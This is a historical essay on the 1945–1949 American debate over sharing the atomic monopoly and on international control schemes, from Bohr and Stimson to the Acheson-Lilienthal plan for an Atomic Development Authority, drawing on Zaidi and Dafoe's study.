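# Preventing arms races in new technology, and whether a monopolist will share control

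## What did the United States hold in 1945, and what would sharing it have meant?

When the Second World War ended in September 1945, only the United States could make an atomic bomb. Within months its government was considering whether to put the technology under an international body, and in 1946 it negotiated with the Soviet Union and other states over how to prevent an arms race in the new weapon. The people involved called their aim the international control of atomic energy, meaning binding international rules, or an international owner, for the materials and plants used to make bombs. The states never reached agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

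The episode raises the questions of whether rivals can agree to prevent an arms race before it starts, and whether a state that alone has a technology will give up that advantage. Both have come up again over later weapons, satellites and now advanced AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the 1940s as a rare case in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race while influential people in the leading government considered surrendering their lead. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put more weight on how decision makers reasoned than on the fact that the talks failed.

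A state or group of allies has a technological monopoly when it alone can make or use a technology. The holder is the state with the monopoly or the lead, and the follower is the rival trying to catch up. In 1945 the United States was the holder, with Britain and Canada as partners, and the Soviet Union was the follower.

### What a holder can share

"Sharing the bomb" can mean at least four different things, and an argument for one of them is not an argument for the rest.

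Scientific information is the easiest to give, and the United States gave some of it almost at once. In August 1945 it published the Smyth report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, notes that the report explained the basic science of the bomb but stayed within limits set for security. The fullest American study of the problem was Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the chairmen of the two groups behind it. Its covering letter distinguished between general scientific knowledge, the know-how needed to run the plants, and the design of the bomb. According to the letter, the information needed just to discuss a control plan might save as much as a year for a country that already had the industry, scientists and ore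 to arm itself within five years. A country working at a slower pace would gain little.

A country can receive the benefits of atomic energy, such as electricity from a reactor or radioactive materials for its hospitals, without learning how to build a bomb. In 1945 most of these benefits were still in the future. A panel that included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer expected working demonstration power units within a few years, though it thought atomic energy would probably be more valuable as a research tool than as a source of power.

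Decision-making power is a say in whether and how anyone uses the technology. The United States had already shared some of it with Britain. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, the two governments promised in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 not to use the bomb against third parties, or tell third parties about it, without each other's consent. On paper, this gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use, although Britain could not yet make one itself.

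Finally, a holder can share the weapon itself by handing bombs, or the plants and material for making them, to another state or an international body. Few advocates of sharing in the 1940s wanted to start there. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, proposed sharing scientific information with all countries while keeping manufacturing and military details secret.

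### Ban, inspection and ownership

Agreements to control a technology also differ in what they forbid. Under a plain ban, states promise not to make or use the weapon but keep running their own mines, reactors and laboratories. Under inspection, they still run those facilities, but outsiders check that nothing from them is used to make bombs. Under international ownership, an international body takes over the dangerous work, and no state may do it.

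If the only rule is a ban on atomic weapons, a government may mine as much uranium as it likes, and its neighbours have only its word about what the ore is for. Inspectors can visit the mine, but to establish the ore's purpose they have to follow it through every later stage. If an international body owns all uranium mining, inspectors don't need to establish a purpose, because anyone else who opens a mine is already breaking the rules. Barnard and colleagues based much of their case on this point. They also wrote that inspection alone would take an estimated 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant of one common type, and that they would have to check people as well as meters and accounts.

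The three overlap in practice. An international owner still needs inspectors to look for secret mines, and every scheme needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. In 1946 the American plan started from international ownership and the Soviet plan started from a ban.

### From ore to bomb

All these schemes relied on the fact that a bomb needs fissile material (here, enriched uranium or plutonium), which is very hard to make. When a nucleus of either absorbs a neutron, a small uncharged particle, it can split, releasing energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, the chain reaction sustains itself. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a good supply of uranium to start the process.

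Natural uranium is no use as an explosive because it is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. A weapon needed uranium that was at least 85% uranium-235, according to Cold War Patriots' *Manhattan Project & Beyond*. There were two ways around this problem, and the United States used both.

The uranium route begins with milling, which separates uranium from the other minerals in the ore and leaves a dry product called yellowcake. Chemical plants then turn yellowcake into compounds suitable for enrichment, such as uranium hexafluoride gas. Enrichment is the hard step because the two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to sort them by a slight difference in weight. Gaseous diffusion repeatedly pushes the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster. Electromagnetic separation uses magnets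 to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more. A third method, liquid thermal diffusion, relies on a difference in temperature. The Americans built a plant for each method at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, wanted speed more than efficiency, and according to the Nuclear Museum, he ordered work on all possible methods at once.

The plutonium route avoids enrichment. Engineers load natural uranium into a reactor, which people in the 1940s called a pile. The chain reaction in the uranium-235 releases neutrons, and some of the uranium-238 absorbs them and becomes plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can then separate it from the uranium. The Hanford site in Washington State produced plutonium this way.

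Both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb consumed large amounts of ore. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* says one uranium bomb required 8,300 kilograms of natural uranium. A plutonium bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the Hanford reactors had to irradiate about 24,000 kilograms of uranium to produce it.

Compared with this, the uranium bomb was fairly easy. The K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project* describes it as a relatively simple gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The plutonium bomb needed a more complex design that squeezes the metal inward from all sides. Once a government had enough enriched uranium, it was therefore close to having a weapon, but without fissile material even the best design was useless. That is why planners in 1946 spent so much effort on mines and factories.

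Simply closing the factories was not an option because atomic energy is a dual-use technology, whose civilian and military uses share most of their equipment. A reactor that produces heat for a power station also produces plutonium. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. Barnard and colleagues called the two lines of development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. They hoped that engineers could treat some reactor fuel so that it would not readily explode, but estimated that, even then, about half of all atomic power would have to come from plants capable of making material for bombs.

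The one weak point in their physics was that they saw no prospect of reproducing on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in November 1952. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium remained the indispensable material.

### The American position at the end of the war

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, employed well over 600,000 people in all, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge and Hanford made the fissile material, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons.

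The United States built the bomb with help from other countries. Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, then paused it for lack of resources and moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner. Canada reopened a mine to supply uranium, but the largest source was in the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière supplied about two-thirds of the project's uranium, and the National Park Service doubts that the United States could have built the bombs of 1945 without the Congolese ore.

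The partnership with Britain was close but rested partly on a personal agreement between the two countries' leaders. In September 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, to continue full collaboration after the war and keep the bomb in the "utmost secrecy". Roosevelt did not show the written agreement to any of his advisers. When he died in April 1945, his successor, Harry Truman, took office without knowing it existed.

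The Soviet Union had its own bomb programme during the war, and it had spies. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first American test, Truman mentioned to Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it. According to the Department of Energy, he already knew about the bomb from Soviet espionage, and Truman was unaware of this. The Soviet Union still lacked the fissile material for a bomb in 1945, and it sped up its work after Hiroshima. American guesses about how long it would need to build one ranged from three or four years (Bush and Conant) to twenty (Groves), and it took about four.

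The stock of finished weapons was tiny. A little over a month after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army Air Forces asked Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The history blog Restricted Data estimates that there was then enough fissile material on hand for one bomb, perhaps two. The official totals, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, show how slowly production got going:

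| Year | Built during the year | Total in stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 |

Higher numbers also circulate. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 6 weapons for 1945 and 235 for 1949.

Hardly anyone knew these totals at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed American atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The public therefore argued in 1946 over giving up the arsenal without knowing how small it was. Most of what the United States held was in its plants, its access to ore and the experience of the people who had made the program work, rather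 than in finished bombs.

### Timeline, 1944 to 1949

The main dates, mostly as Zaidi and Dafoe and Wu give them, are these:

- **May to August 1944:** The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Churchill, and then Roosevelt, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control.
- **16 July 1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
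- **15 November 1945:** The United States, Britain and Canada issue the Agreed Declaration, which calls for international action to control atomic energy.
- **December 1945:** At a conference in Moscow, the Soviet Union agrees to a United Nations commission on the subject.
- **January 1946:** The United Nations General Assembly sets up that body, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC).
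- **March 1946:** The State Department releases the Acheson-Lilienthal report.
- **14 June 1946:** Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presents the United States' plan to the UNAEC.
- **19 June 1946:** Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presents a rival plan.
- **December 1946:** The UNAEC votes on the Baruch Plan, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.
- **May 1948:** The UNAEC reports that its talks have reached a stalemate.
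- **August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.

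## Why did American leaders consider giving up the atomic monopoly, and why did they hesitate?

Most of the Americans who wanted to give up the atomic monopoly believed the country would lose it anyway. If the Soviet Union could build a bomb within a few years, the United States could seek an agreement while it still had something to offer, or it could wait and face a rival that had armed itself in secret. Officials who hesitated expected the monopoly to last much longer, or thought that even a few years of it were too useful to give away. The argument began in 1944 among the few people who knew about the bomb and reached the cabinet in September 1945.

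### Warnings from inside the project

Niels Bohr learned of the Anglo-American project in the autumn of 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark. According to F. G. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* (1999), Bohr knew that the Soviet Union had been aware of the work since 1942 and was convinced that it would do everything it could to catch up. He set out his case in a memorandum of 3 July 1944, which he later quoted in an open letter to the United Nations. In the Nuclear Museum's text of that letter, he warns that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". In March 1945 he added that simpler production methods would probably soon put the weapon within reach of any large industrial nation.

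Bohr proposed openness, with every country having full access to scientific discoveries and every major industrial and military enterprise open to international control. A standing committee of experts would keep the rules up to date. He wanted the wartime allies to start talking before anyone used the bomb, because he thought early consultation would build the trust they needed for other agreements. But as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, he gave no specifics on verification, the order of steps, or what to do with existing plants and weapons.

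Bohr met Roosevelt in August 1944 and left believing that he had made an impression, but he had mostly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk. In their Hyde Park agreement the next month, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. People who had worked with him were less worried. Bush wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

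*Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) describes a White House meeting on 22 September at which Roosevelt favoured complete exchange with Britain after the war. Bush could not say what he thought because a British adviser was in the room. He feared that working too closely with Britain, without considering the rest of the world, would damage relations with the Soviet Union over the bomb. The memo also shows how badly ideas were misunderstood under wartime secrecy. Bush thought Bohr wanted the British and Americans to control the bomb after the war and keep the peace that way, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written.

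Bush and James Conant put their own view to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, in a memorandum dated 30 September 1944. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg trace the memorandum to the pair's worry about Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. They thought the United States could not monopolise the raw materials, and warned that far more powerful hydrogen bombs were possible. They proposed exchanging scientific information and creating an international organisation whose inspectors would have unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

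The two men most feared a secret arms race. In October 1944 Bush suggested testing their approach on germ warfare, which officials could discuss more openly than the bomb. He reasoned that if biologists from every country met regularly and shared public health data, outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing a large secret weapons programme. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, considers this too optimistic, since a state can run a separate hidden programme and its scientists can lie to their foreign colleagues. The objection applies equally to Bohr. Without inspectors, scientific exchange might reveal a secret programme but could not rule one out.

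Lower-ranking scientists in the project reached similar conclusions. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the Jeffries Report of November 1944 and the Franck Report of June 1945, which a committee led by the physicist James Franck wrote at the project's Chicago laboratory. These scientists told policymakers that an arms race could follow, that there was no "atomic secret" the country could keep, and that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years.

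### Stimson changes his mind

In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman on 25 April that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States almost certainly could not keep its monopoly indefinitely. He was much less sure what to ask for in return for sharing. In December 1944 he had advised Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union nothing without a real concession, such as more freedom inside the country. In his diary for May 1945 he called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy.

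That month he also set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on using the bomb in the war and on atomic policy afterwards. Bush and Conant argued for exchanging information within an international control organisation. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to push ahead alone and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The committee tentatively sided with Byrnes, concluding that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow. When Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June, he described a control committee with full powers of inspection, but said the United States should disclose no secrets until such a body existed. He thought that if the Soviet Union refused, the United States could build up enough fissile material to avoid being caught helpless.

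Stimson's terms became harder at the Potsdam conference in July. After a few days of watching Soviet officials at work in occupied Germany, he wrote in *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* that no world organisation could control the bomb effectively if one of its leading members was a police state without free speech. He concluded that the United States should go slowly and look for ways to use its head start to bring about change inside the Soviet Union. He took some encouragement from the rights that the Soviet constitution of 1936 promised on paper. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, agreed with Stimson about the problem but thought the Soviet government was unlikely to change its system. Truman read the paper and told Stimson he agreed with it.

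Seven weeks later Stimson dropped the condition. In a letter to Truman dated 11 September, sent with his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he still thought a change in Soviet attitudes to liberty important, but he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb to force one. He expected Moscow to resent the demand so much that an agreement would become less likely, and he thought any real change would take too long to wait for. He now hoped that cooperation over the bomb would hasten the change he had previously wanted to see first.

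In the memorandum, Stimson compared two risks. If the United States approached the Soviet Union at once, it would be gambling on Soviet good faith, and the Soviet Union might start producing bombs a little sooner. If it kept negotiating on other matters with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb of their own. Stimson judged the second risk greater. He thought the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb, but that the exact number mattered much less than whether it was a willing partner by then.

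He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one in war unless the others agreed. The three could share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of later work. He insisted that the United States make the offer directly to Moscow, with British backing. He argued that Soviet leaders would not take a conference of many small nations seriously, and that France, China and the United Nations could be included later.

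Stimson's proposal would have given Stalin a veto over American use of the bomb, much as the Quebec Agreement had given Churchill one, but not the bomb itself or the means to make it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the proposal ill thought-out because Stimson didn't consider safeguards or penalties. Without inspectors, Washington would have had no good way to tell whether the Soviet programme had stopped. They also suggest that his coming retirement made the idea easier to propose, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. That may be so, but his letter also explains that he changed his position because he no longer believed his earlier demand would work.

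### The cabinet meeting of 21 September 1945

Stimson presented his proposal to the cabinet on his seventy-eighth birthday, which was also his last day in office. The brief minutes, the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), give the position of each speaker:

| Position | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Agreed with Stimson | Dean Acheson (State), Robert Patterson (War), Lewis Schwellenbach (Labor), Philip Fleming (Federal Works), Paul McNutt (Federal Security), John Blandford (Housing) |
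| Leaned towards him | Robert Hannegan (Post Office), Henry Wallace (Commerce), Abe Fortas (Interior) |
| Wanted to wait | Julius Krug (War Production), John Snyder (War Mobilization), Senator Kenneth McKellar |
| Disagreed | Fred Vinson (Treasury), Tom Clark (Attorney General), Clinton Anderson (Agriculture) |
| Took no clear side | James Forrestal (Navy), Leo Crowley (Foreign Economic Administration) |

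Stimson told the meeting that the United States had no secret to give away, because the secret would come out on its own. Acheson saw no alternative to Stimson's approach. Wallace said that nobody could restrain science. Fortas argued that protecting the secret would hold back industrial uses of atomic energy, and that once industry was using the principles, the secret would not last long anyway.

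Vinson made the fullest case against sharing atomic information. He asked why the United States should share it and not information about every other weapon, and whether the country would give everything and receive nothing. He also recalled that the United States had scrapped much of its navy after the First World War and then, as he saw it, ignored the danger until Japan attacked. Clark wanted the country to stay militarily strong. Krug agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months before deciding, for a cooling-off period. Snyder thought the United States could use the delay to find out how far other nations would cooperate.

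Vinson and Anderson argued against giving away the secret of the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. His plan centred on a direct approach to Moscow, with limits on making and using bombs. Truman had to point out that he was considering an exchange of scientific knowledge only, not industrial knowledge. After the meeting, Patterson sent Truman a memorandum, *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, in which he also pointed out that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing how to make the bomb as a weapon. Stimson was partly to blame for the confusion, because he had written of "sharing in the atomic weapon" in his letter of 11 September.

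The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic, which is hard to reconcile with minutes in which six speakers agreed with Stimson and three disagreed. But it isn't clear what the six were agreeing to. Some may have meant only that basic science would spread whatever the government did. Patterson, at least, backed the whole plan in writing. He also gave the main argument for it, that American control of the bomb would last twenty years "at the outside" and that policy should start from this fact.

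The same argument appeared in newspapers. Three days after the meeting, *Atomic Bomb Secret* (Papers Past) carried a report that Truman was believed to think he was justified in withholding the bomb from Stalin because Stalin had refused to share Soviet rocket guns and tanks during the war.

### From the cabinet to Moscow

Truman told Stimson that he agreed the United States must take Russia into its confidence, but he never fully committed to the plan. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements under which nations would renounce the bomb. He named Britain and Canada as the first countries to consult and did not name the Soviet Union. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with anyone.

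Meanwhile Byrnes had tried the opposite approach. He went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September intending, according to Stimson's diary, to use the bomb as an implied threat. At one tense moment Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The Soviet delegation conceded little, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. He did not want talks on international control either, and told colleagues on 10 October that he would urge Truman to postpone them.

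A visit by the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, forced the government to settle on something. On 3 November, a week before the meeting, Byrnes asked Bush for a plan. Bush proposed three stages:

1. All nations open their basic research laboratories to foreign scientists.
2. They exchange practical information, such as industrial uses of atomic energy, while an inspection system comes into operation.
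3. They agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States converts its bombs to those uses.

The stages addressed the objection that the United States might give everything and receive nothing, because the United States could stop if an earlier stage went badly. But it would also keep its bombs until the last stage, after it had learned about Soviet facilities. Bush suggested inviting the Soviet Union to co-sponsor the proposal, but he proposed negotiating at the United Nations, which Stimson had warned against. Byrnes liked this part of the plan because it postponed direct bargaining with Moscow.

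Byrnes then asked what the country should do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves suggested that it keep producing fissile material but announce, once talks had reached a suitable point, that it would not assemble the material into bombs. It could store the metal in bars for future power stations and invite inspectors to check them once an inspection system existed. The offer was modest, since the United States could still turn the bars into bombs after a period of preparation, but notably, Groves put his name to it. Attlee and King accepted the substance of Bush's plan, and on 15 November the three leaders issued the Agreed Declaration, which Bush had largely drafted.

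Byrnes took a revised proposal to Moscow in December. State Department officials had loosened it so that the parties could start one stage before finishing the previous one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes angered Truman by leaving out key passages on the stages when he presented it, and he had to put them back. He had told powerful sceptics in Congress little about his plans, and they later worked against him. Still, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

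By then the United States had publicly committed itself to international control before getting anything in return. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman lost bargaining power by doing so. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Acheson to work out American policy, partly to keep atomic policy within the State Department and out of the hands of Congress.

### The case for keeping the bomb

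The military argument for keeping the monopoly began with the size of the Soviet army. After both sides demobilised, the Soviet Union kept about 175 divisions, while the Western powers had roughly 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and 400,000 in the rest of western Europe, excluding Britain. American intelligence expected Soviet forces to greatly outnumber their opponents in any war in Europe or mainland Asia. Many officials therefore saw the bomb as the cheapest way to deter an invasion that their own shrinking army could not stop. A ban on atomic weapons would have left this imbalance in place, so Groves and others held that the United States could give up the bomb only if the world enforceably outlawed war itself.

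Others valued the bomb because it might help them win concessions. Byrnes's experience in London is weak evidence against this, since it was only one conference and he had nothing specific to threaten. Officials also worried that negotiators might have to reveal how few bombs the country had, and that any technical detail could help Soviet engineers who were trying to copy the American process.

Groves (1945) wrote in the April *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that if the United States stayed ahead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace much greater. In January 1946 he told Congress that the country had to choose between a realistic and enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and exclusive supremacy for itself and its dependable allies. He said that if atomic weapons were to exist, America must have "the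 best, the biggest and the most".

These arguments were much stronger if the monopoly was going to last. The United States could use a twenty-year monopoly to protect Europe and negotiate later from a position of strength, but a four-year monopoly would leave it little time to gain anything before it faced an armed and resentful Soviet Union.

### Four years or twenty

Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years, counted from their memorandum of September 1944, pointed to a Soviet bomb by the autumn of 1948. This was close, as the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, less than a year later and four years after Hiroshima. By the spring of 1945 Groves was arguing that it would take twenty years, and from November he usually gave the same figure, which pointed to the mid-1960s. Military planners shared much of his optimism. In one of their war plans, Pincher, they assumed that the monopoly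 would most probably last until 1956.

One of Groves's two main reasons for his estimate was that he thought Soviet industry too crude for the work. He later compared the Soviet Union and the United States to an oxcart and an automobile. This view was common in Washington, where people joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Yet the Soviet Union could clearly afford a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that its annual output was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

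His other reason was uranium. Groves was trying to buy up the world's supply of ore through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American purchasing body. In September 1944 he predicted that the United States could control 90% of the high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, and in December 1945 he claimed that the trust controlled 97% of the world's uranium output and 65% of its thorium. He believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, and that using it quickly would take a revolution in extraction techniques. If he had been right, the monopoly might have lasted far longer, but the Soviet Union was able to get high-grade uranium.

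Few people were in a position to point out the flaw. Groves treated ore purchases as a state secret, so he could cite secret knowledge without exposing it to criticism. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought that the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly soon, but the project's compartmentalized security rules prevented them from arguing the point properly. Groves also won arguments by telling opponents that they did not know enough. The public trusted his forecasts more than anyone else's because he was the person most likely to have secret information. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly, early in 1946, directly to Groves.

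Many policymakers were so sure of the estimated American lead that they opposed setting up a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, which would have helped check the estimate.

### What the public wanted

In polls in September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries. Over 90% of the members of Congress polled also objected. Yet about 90% of the public thought other countries would soon build bombs of their own.

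These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a person can expect a rival to succeed eventually and still see no reason to help. But they show that accepting Stimson's premise did not lead most people to his conclusion. Responses also depended on the question, as people opposed giving something away but supported a promise that bound everyone. In October, only 17% favoured control through the United Nations Security Council, while 67% wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs as a weapon of war.

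The idea of a single "atomic secret" shaped the debate. Scientists had little success explaining that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial skill and money, partly because opponents of international control, including Groves, kept talking about a secret. Truman could not ignore this belief. Forrestal said the bomb belonged to the American people and the government should not give it away without their approval, which polls suggested they would not grant.

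### Britain

The United States was reluctant to share atomic information with Britain as well as with the Soviet Union. British scientists had pushed the Americans into starting a full-scale bomb programme, but once it was under way in 1942, the Americans restricted what they told Britain. Churchill had to press hard to regain full exchange, which the Quebec Agreement restored in August 1943. The Hyde Park agreement extended the exchange past the defeat of Japan, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

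Truman ignored the promise when he eventually found out about it. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which restricted the sharing of atomic information with every foreign country, including Britain. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in October 1952.

Some of the American hesitation came from people who favoured international control, such as Bush, who objected to an exclusive arrangement with Britain because he thought it would provoke the Soviet Union. Others worried about leaks, with some reason, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information about it to Soviet intelligence. Britain lost access within a year of the war's end, although it had contributed to the bomb and had written promises from a president, claims on American trust that the Soviet Union lacked.

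### Preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, rather than share the monopoly or wait for it to end. Zaidi and Dafoe name several American generals who argued for this, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. The political scientist James Burnham proposed bringing down the Soviet state through subversion, and using air strikes if that failed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the American plan for international control or face atomic attack on its nuclear facilities.

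The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually thought of as a pacifist, also called for the United States to threaten war. A listener at one of his speeches remembered him going further and arguing that America should attack while it alone had the bomb, because a war between two nuclear powers would come sooner or later and would be far worse than either world war. This argument began from the same premise as Stimson's, that the monopoly would soon end, but Stimson thought that how the United States treated the Soviet Union would help decide whether war came.

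The United States had strong practical reasons not to attack. In 1946 it had only a handful of bombs and was short of equipment and crews to assemble and deliver them. Planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet atomic sites, which were scattered over a large area. The United States had also sent most of its army home, and even a limited strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army overran much of Europe and millions of people died.

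Most Americans did not want another war, and some officials thought that starting one would violate the country's principles. Others believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without fighting. The government also expected to stay ahead for many years, so it had no reason to hurry. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a strike could have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its facilities were. A more accurate forecast would therefore have strengthened the case for both an attack and an agreement.

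Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Some members of Congress began to discuss it openly, while Acheson, by then secretary of state, voiced serious concern. Zaidi and Dafoe also write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. The date cannot be right for Truman, because Dwight Eisenhower succeeded him in January 1953, seven months before that test.

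## How was international control of atomic energy meant to work?

By the start of 1946 American officials had argued about international control for more than a year without a detailed plan. That January Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which produced one, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Countries would keep their research laboratories and some of their power stations, and would lease the fuel for them from the ADA.

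### Seven weeks of work

Besides Acheson, the committee's members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. Byrnes had asked them to study safeguards. At their first meeting, on 14 January, they decided they could not do this without a plan for the safeguards to fit into. On 23 January they appointed five consultants to write one. The chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were business executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric.

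The consultants finished in just over seven weeks. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, spent days questioning scientists, geologists and engineers, and from 25 February met almost continuously. Barnard and colleagues recalled that their views differed widely at first and that they expected only to list several options with their strengths and limits. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They revised it twice after discussions with Acheson's committee and dated the final version 16 March. All five committee members, including Groves, signed a covering letter recommending it as a framework. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy.

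*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls Oppenheimer the group's lead technical adviser and the report's primary author. His main contribution was the idea of controlling bombs by controlling the supply of uranium. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, Oppenheimer believed that international control could not rely on secrecy, because other countries would learn the physics sooner or later. But they could not build a bomb without uranium.

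Oppenheimer also hoped that running atomic energy jointly would change how the great powers dealt with each other. In *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948), he recalled that the field had seemed promising because it was international by tradition and governments had not yet settled into national ways of controlling it. He and his colleagues thought cooperation there might set a pattern for other subjects.

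### Why inspecting national plants would fail

Many people's first idea in 1945 was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. The consultants studied this option first, with help from Manhattan Project experts on inspection, and unanimously rejected it.

Part of the problem was technical. Inspectors would have to follow uranium through every stage of production, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that an agency that only inspected would soon know less than the engineers it was checking. Inspectors can't look for a process they have never heard of, and a government that meant to cheat would hide any discoveries that made cheating easier.

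The consultants gave more weight to the human problems. They doubted that enough highly qualified people would want a job auditing and looking for bad faith, and expected it to attract the kind of men who had joined Prohibition squads. The inspectors would be foreigners with legal immunities who would question employees of every rank, see industrial secrets, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would dislike this as much as anyone. Sooner or later someone would bribe or threaten an inspector, or accuse a government of doing so, and a technical check would turn into a political quarrel.

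Inspection would also not remove the main reason for cheating. If every country ran its own plutonium reactors, each would have to worry that a rival was about to convert its reactors to military use, and this fear would be a motive to start a secret programme. The consultants expected countries to compete for uranium far more intensely than they already did for oil.

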